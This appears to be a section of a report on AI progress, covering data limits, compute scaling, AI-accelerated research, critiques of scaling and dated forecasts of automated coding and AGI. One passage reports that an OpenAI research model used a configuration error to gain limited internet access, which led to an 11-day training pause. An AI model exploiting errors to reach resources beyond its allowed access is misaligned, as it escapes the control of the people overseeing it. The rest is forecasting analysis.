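Local opposition is another obstacle to new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it caused at least 20 American projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026, and that developers cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That sum is about 12 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so the opposition has slowed the expansion without stopping it.

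### Text and its substitutes

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for its quality and the value of repeating it. Their 90 per cent interval was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

How soon that happens depends on how developers divide their compute. For D tokens and r tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule becomes

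training compute ≈ 6 × D² / r

Training on 300 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 54 times Grok 4's compute. At Olmo 3's ratio of 172, it would take only about 6 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, training runs would reach the first level in two and a half years and the second in a little over one. Training smaller models on more text per parameter therefore uses up the stock of text sooner.

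Developers can also have models write training data, as they did for more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training data. Training a model on its own output adds little new information unless something separates the good output from the bad. If a model solves a tenth of a set of mathematics problems and a program checks its answers, the answers that pass are better than the model's average, so training on them can improve it. The new information comes from the checker, so this method suits mathematics and code better than tasks like judging a business plan.

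Researchers disagree about how strongly data will limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and earlier work by Ho and colleagues suggesting that most of it gets more out of existing data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of web text probably brings a one-time gain. Developers may find it easier to keep adding tasks for post-training, and AI could help design them.

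If the growth continues, progress may become more uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90 per cent success rate, the forecast is tasks that would take people hours or days.

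### Growth continues because AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files, and says the trend could lead to AI that builds its own successors. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of the company's measurements. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

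This expectation depends on a feedback loop. A better model must make research more productive, and the extra research must improve the next model by at least as much again. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

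The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to have tripled each year, so the return is 1. The ECI rises by 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

One estimate is that each point of model capability raises staff productivity by about 9 per cent. It is based on Anthropic's staff saying that Claude made them four times as productive when its models had gained about 16 points (4^(1/16) is about 1.09). At that rate, each point gained from more compute would lead to another 0.56 points through research, then 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. Such feedback amplifies improvements from outside sources, such as compute, but can't sustain growth by itself.

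The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. However, they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the upper figure in a METR survey of technical workers, gives only 4 per cent per point. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

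Some evidence suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. METR reviewed Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. It attributed most of the speedup to AI, but was uncertain about this. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). This spending is only indirect evidence of how much AI helps the researchers.

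Stages of research that AI doesn't speed up can also stall the loop. If two stages take equal time and AI makes one of them ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up that stage further can never make the whole process twice as fast. Experiments that need scarce compute could be the stage that holds research back. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare current agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. The small gains that agents made on the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already optimised heavily, are consistent with this comparison.

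### Growth slows as inputs become harder to expand

Toby Ord expects reinforcement learning to become too expensive to scale after one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, leaving developers to rely on costlier inference. His forecast assumes that better methods won't offset the rising costs. The cash shortfalls at Google, Meta and Amazon support his concern about cost. But demand is also growing fast, with Google Cloud's revenue more than doubling in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling.

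Slower growth in compute would not by itself stop progress. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, annual progress would fall by about a quarter, assuming each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

The drop would be larger if new methods pay off only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for much past progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

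capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. Developers may have produced such algorithms because compute was growing, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

Safety problems can also interrupt training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days. At 15 ECI points a year, an 11-day delay sets progress back by less than half a point, so pauses would have to be much longer or more frequent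 to noticeably change the trend.

### Language models lack something that scale won't supply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that scaling up text models is not enough. In his view, a machine needs to predict events in abstract terms and plan using a model of the world learned largely from sources such as video. He has also argued in talks that an LLM's errors accumulate, because each token it writes has some chance of making the answer wrong.

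Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed out in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that the quantities they predict don't measure understanding. He wanted to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Both positions hold only if some important ability stays out of reach of language models, however large they become. The models' record on long tasks gives both positions some support. Errors accumulate, a model that sees its own mistakes makes more of them, and OpenAI's agents still fail many tasks that would take a person a few hours.

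But models have repeatedly overcome specific limits. The Word in Context benchmark had seemed beyond models trained on next-token prediction until PaLM scored above chance, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months. LeCun's argument about errors assumes that a model can't notice and repair them, which reasoning models sometimes do. Models may also lack judgement about which research to pursue, often called taste. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, though only on tasks with checkable outcomes.

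Recent models' abilities also come from reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning, so these successes don't fully refute the claim that larger text predictors alone would not have been enough. They are stronger evidence against the view that systems built around a language model have reached a dead end.

### Dated forecasts

Much of the spread between forecasts arises because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved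 his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

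| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Not clearly stated at the time |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Not clearly stated at the time |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60 per cent by January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI able to build its successor alone | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 | None given |
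| Superforecasters on the panel | AGI | Median 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | AGI | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The panel's median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. A person could consistently expect automated coding in 2028 and AGI in 2050, since programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check. Sentinel, another forecasting group, gives 2039 as its median date for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe.

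The AI Futures Project's dates moved slightly earlier again in August 2026. In his simplest calculation, Kokotajlo derives such a date from three estimates: AI now makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in mid-2028. If coding is now only 1.04 times as fast, his approximate lower bound, the date moves to 2030.

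Extrapolations from time horizons and from revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also assume that a recent trend will continue.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting panels have tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scores forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which covered AI and other subjects, but both were too cautious about AI benchmarks. The experts gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that models achieved on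 MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

The institute's 2026 panel faced the same problem within weeks. It forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

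The AI Futures Project has instead overestimated the speed of progress. In August it compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and judged that they were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. It had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and had expected AI to become more prominent in public opinion than it has. It had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, so part of its error came from misjudging conditions at the time. Lifland had distrusted the group's earlier model, which predicted superhuman coding, a slightly stronger milestone, for December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.
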